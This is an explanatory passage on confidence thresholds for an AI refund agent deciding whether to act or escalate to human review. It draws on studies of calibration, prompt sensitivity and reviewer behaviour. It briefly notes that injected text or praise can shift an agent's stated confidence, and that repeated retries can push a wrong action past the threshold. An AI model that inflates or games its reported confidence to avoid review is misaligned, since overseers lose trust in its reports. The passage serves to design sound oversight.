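Wang and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to answer when mistakes cost points extends to any action, as long as the only alternative is to do nothing, which gains and loses nothing. If a right action brings a benefit $B$, a wrong one brings a loss $L$, and the action has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is $pB - (1-p)L$. This is positive only when

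$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}.$$

Suppose a correct refund for the kettle is worth $10 to the shop in goodwill, and a wrong one costs $90 (the $80 payment plus $10 in fees). The threshold is then 90/(10 + 90), or 90%. If payments marked "90%" are right only 60% of the time, the shop gains 0.6 × $10 and loses 0.4 × $90 per payment on average, a net loss of $30.

The threshold falls if the shop can undo its mistakes. If it could recover most of a wrong payment, so that an error cost only $30, the threshold would be 75%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or low-confidence.

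Often the alternative is to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the cost of a review, $c_\ell$, with the cost of an error, $c_w$. Acting without review costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, so the agent should act when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a review costs $4.50 and an error costs $90, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 95%. This assumes reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of cases wrong, review is worth less and the threshold drops to 90%.

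DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in either direction in the agent's estimate raises expected costs. An agent that is ten points overconfident and uses the 95% threshold acts whenever the true probability is above 85%. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar result for agents that can hand over a task partway through. The better calibrated the agent's estimate of success, the smaller the avoidable cost, and confident errors do the most damage.

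### Measuring before setting a threshold

The threshold applies to the true chance of being right, so the shop needs to audit outcomes for each type of decision separately before using it. Suppose it audits 100 payments marked "90%". Of the 80 for late returns, 78 are right, and of the 20 for damage claims, 12 are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the reported confidence looks perfectly calibrated and the payments break even. But the shop gains $600 on the late returns and loses $600 on the damage claims. It would do better to approve the late returns and review the damage claims.

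DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found offsetting errors in GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy, which they inferred from how often the model passed decisions to a person. The estimates averaged 80%, close to the actual accuracy of 78%. For particular groups of decisions, though, they ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Some payments above the threshold can also lose money even when average accuracy above it is high. If 75 approved payments are all right and another 25, with lower stated confidence, are right 80% of the time, the average is 95%. But those 25 lose an average of $10 each, so the shop should raise its threshold to exclude them.

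A new model requires new measurements, even if it comes from the same family. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each would act half the time. That point was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. A shop that lets the agent decide whether to act could end up with a much longer or shorter review queue after switching between them. Putting the threshold in the shop's software avoids that problem, but a reported "90%" may still correspond to a different accuracy with the new model.

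Changing the prompt can also change how many answers fall below a confidence threshold, even when accuracy barely moves. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed mainly in their prompts. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but a rule that flagged answers with a score below 0.99 for human review flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of them, depending on the configuration.

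In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged answers were right, compared with 69.6% of all answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged almost nothing, and accuracy among the unflagged answers barely changed. The score was a token probability, and when reasoning came first, Yorke's procedure may have measured it before the model reached its final answer, so some of the difference may come from the procedure. Stated confidence doesn't have this problem, but Kim and Kang note that it also changes with the prompt and the rating scale.

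Yorke also reviewed 37 UK and EU policy documents. Both sets call for new tests after a change but leave many choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations involved.

Even with the same model and prompt, new kinds of cases can make a threshold unsafe. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a probe on a two-billion-parameter model's activations to predict whether its answers were right. Of the answers that scored above 0.5, 95% were right on questions like those in training, but only 88% were right on six unfamiliar sets of questions. At the shop's costs, it would gain $5 per decision with 95% accuracy and lose $2 per decision with 88%.

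If staff audit only the payments below the threshold, they will never see this happen. Alves and Vermeersch recommend also reviewing a share of the high-confidence answers. That share can't be tiny, because even if 90 of 100 audited payments are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 83% to 94%, so the average result per payment could be anywhere from a $7 loss to a $4 gain.

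### Few numbers, few thresholds

Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold. An accuracy-rejection curve shows this problem. To draw one, the analyst rejects the least confident decisions first and plots the accuracy of the rest against the share rejected.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, Amazon) reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-32B labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values, and it stated 95% for more than half of the sentences. One confidence threshold rejected 23.6% of its labels and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. Anyone who needed 98% accuracy had to reject another 16% of all the labels,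 which all had the same stated confidence, although the figures imply that about 95% of them were right.

Choosing at random within that group would reject fewer labels. By the same figures, rejecting about 26% of all labels would bring the rest to 98% on average. For refunds, though, some customers would wait for a review while others with the same score wouldn't, purely by chance.

Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the stated number with a probability-weighted average over the digits the model might have written. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is certainly 5, the score is 92. On the film reviews, this produced 630 distinct values and reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of reviews. The method requires token probabilities, and it mostly adds possible thresholds but does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones.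 Average AUROC across four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

A different scale may help a little. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses on the usual scale. Asking models for a number from 0 to 20 made their confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they favoured round numbers even on irregular ranges.

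Good calibration doesn't solve the problem. Alves and Vermeersch measured how many of their small model's answers a system could accept without review while keeping those answers at a target accuracy. Almost all the questions tested reading comprehension, and the model got about 80% right.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
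| Stated by the model | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Probe on activations | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but was useless for deciding which answers to accept. It took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and no threshold selected a set of answers that was even 90% accurate. The probe had the highest calibration error because it was underconfident, and Platt scaling almost entirely corrected this. AUROC can also be misleading here. The token probability's AUROC was a respectable 0.80, but so many wrong answers had high scores that the system could accept few answers at the stricter target.

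### What each use requires

Approving payments is the most demanding use of a confidence report. Other uses need less.

| Use | Calibration | Discrimination | Independent check of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering cases for review | Only if stakes differ | Yes | The reviewer provides it |
| Deciding whether to retry | Only to weigh costs | Yes | Before any payment |
| Recording what the agent declared | No | No | No |
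| Authorising an action | Yes, near the threshold | Yes | Yes |

If all refunds are for similar amounts, staff can start with those with the lowest confidence and work upwards until they run out of time, so only the order matters. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, 43% of the answers in the probe's review queue at the 95% target were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

If the amounts differ, staff should start with the largest expected loss, and calibration matters again. An $80 refund at 60% confidence has an expected loss of $32, and an $800 refund at 90% has an expected loss of $80, so the larger refund comes first. If the agent is actually right 99% of the time when it reports 90%, the larger refund's expected loss is only $8, and the smaller refund comes first.

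A ranking also lets the shop limit the queue to what staff can handle. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) warns that reviewers who receive too many cases tire and begin to approve everything. It also found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, so a shop should check how often its auditors agree before it treats their verdicts as correct.

For retries, low confidence must predict failure, and a new attempt must have a chance of going better. Restarting research runs with low final confidence worked for Li and colleagues, but another attempt at the kettle case won't produce a photograph. Retrying until the number clears a threshold is dangerous. Suppose the agent gives a certain wrong payment 90% on one attempt in five. If it can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one clears the threshold is

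$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The shop should therefore log every attempt and measure accuracy under the retry rule it actually uses.

A log of the confidence an agent declared is useful even if the numbers are inaccurate, as with Sato's signed declarations. It should identify the model, the prompt and what each number refers to. The log is evidence only of what the agent reported, so the facts of the case need separate evidence.

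Authorising a payment requires all three properties in the table. Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, one in ten payments rated at 90% will be wrong, so the shop's software should independently check what it can, such as whether the order exists, whether the shop has already refunded it and whether the amount exceeds the price paid. These checks can catch some of the errors.

The checks also matter because text the agent reads can change the confidence it reports. Zhang and colleagues found that praise raised stated confidence in the models they tested. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that messages in a conversation lowered stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B and raised it in Phi-4. A customer's message or a retrieved web page could therefore shift the number without changing the facts of the case, and c4tz lists manipulated confidence among the security risks of self-reported confidence.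 The facts that authorise a payment should come from the shop's own records wherever possible.

### How people respond to the number

Reviewers may not use a confidence report as its designers intend. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Participants saw the model's explanations but not its token confidence.

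With ordinary explanations, people's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and opened them with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answer more when the wording was confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful.

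People's judgments improved when the wording matched the model's token confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match, so no participant used a system that always matched them. The result still suggests that the shop should base any wording that staff see on a score it has tested, and keep the explanation short.

Leaving confidence out also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people tend to rely on answers that express no confidence level even more than on strongly worded ones. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong across the five languages they tested. People were also more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English, so the same phrase may affect teams differently.

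Seeing a model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer as a bar did not significantly change how often people agreed with the model or how often they were right, but it did make them less confident in their own answers.

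Another group saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each part. They opened the links supplied with the answer 32% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they also made fewer web searches. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. The diagram differed from the bar in more than level of detail, so the scores alone may not explain the effect. But a report like the one for the cracked kettle could make staff less likely to open the file, even though the report is meant to show them where to look.

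The shop can test for this by putting refunds with known errors into the review queue and counting how many of them staff catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-wrong adviser 21% of the time and the always-right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, participants went along with the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time.
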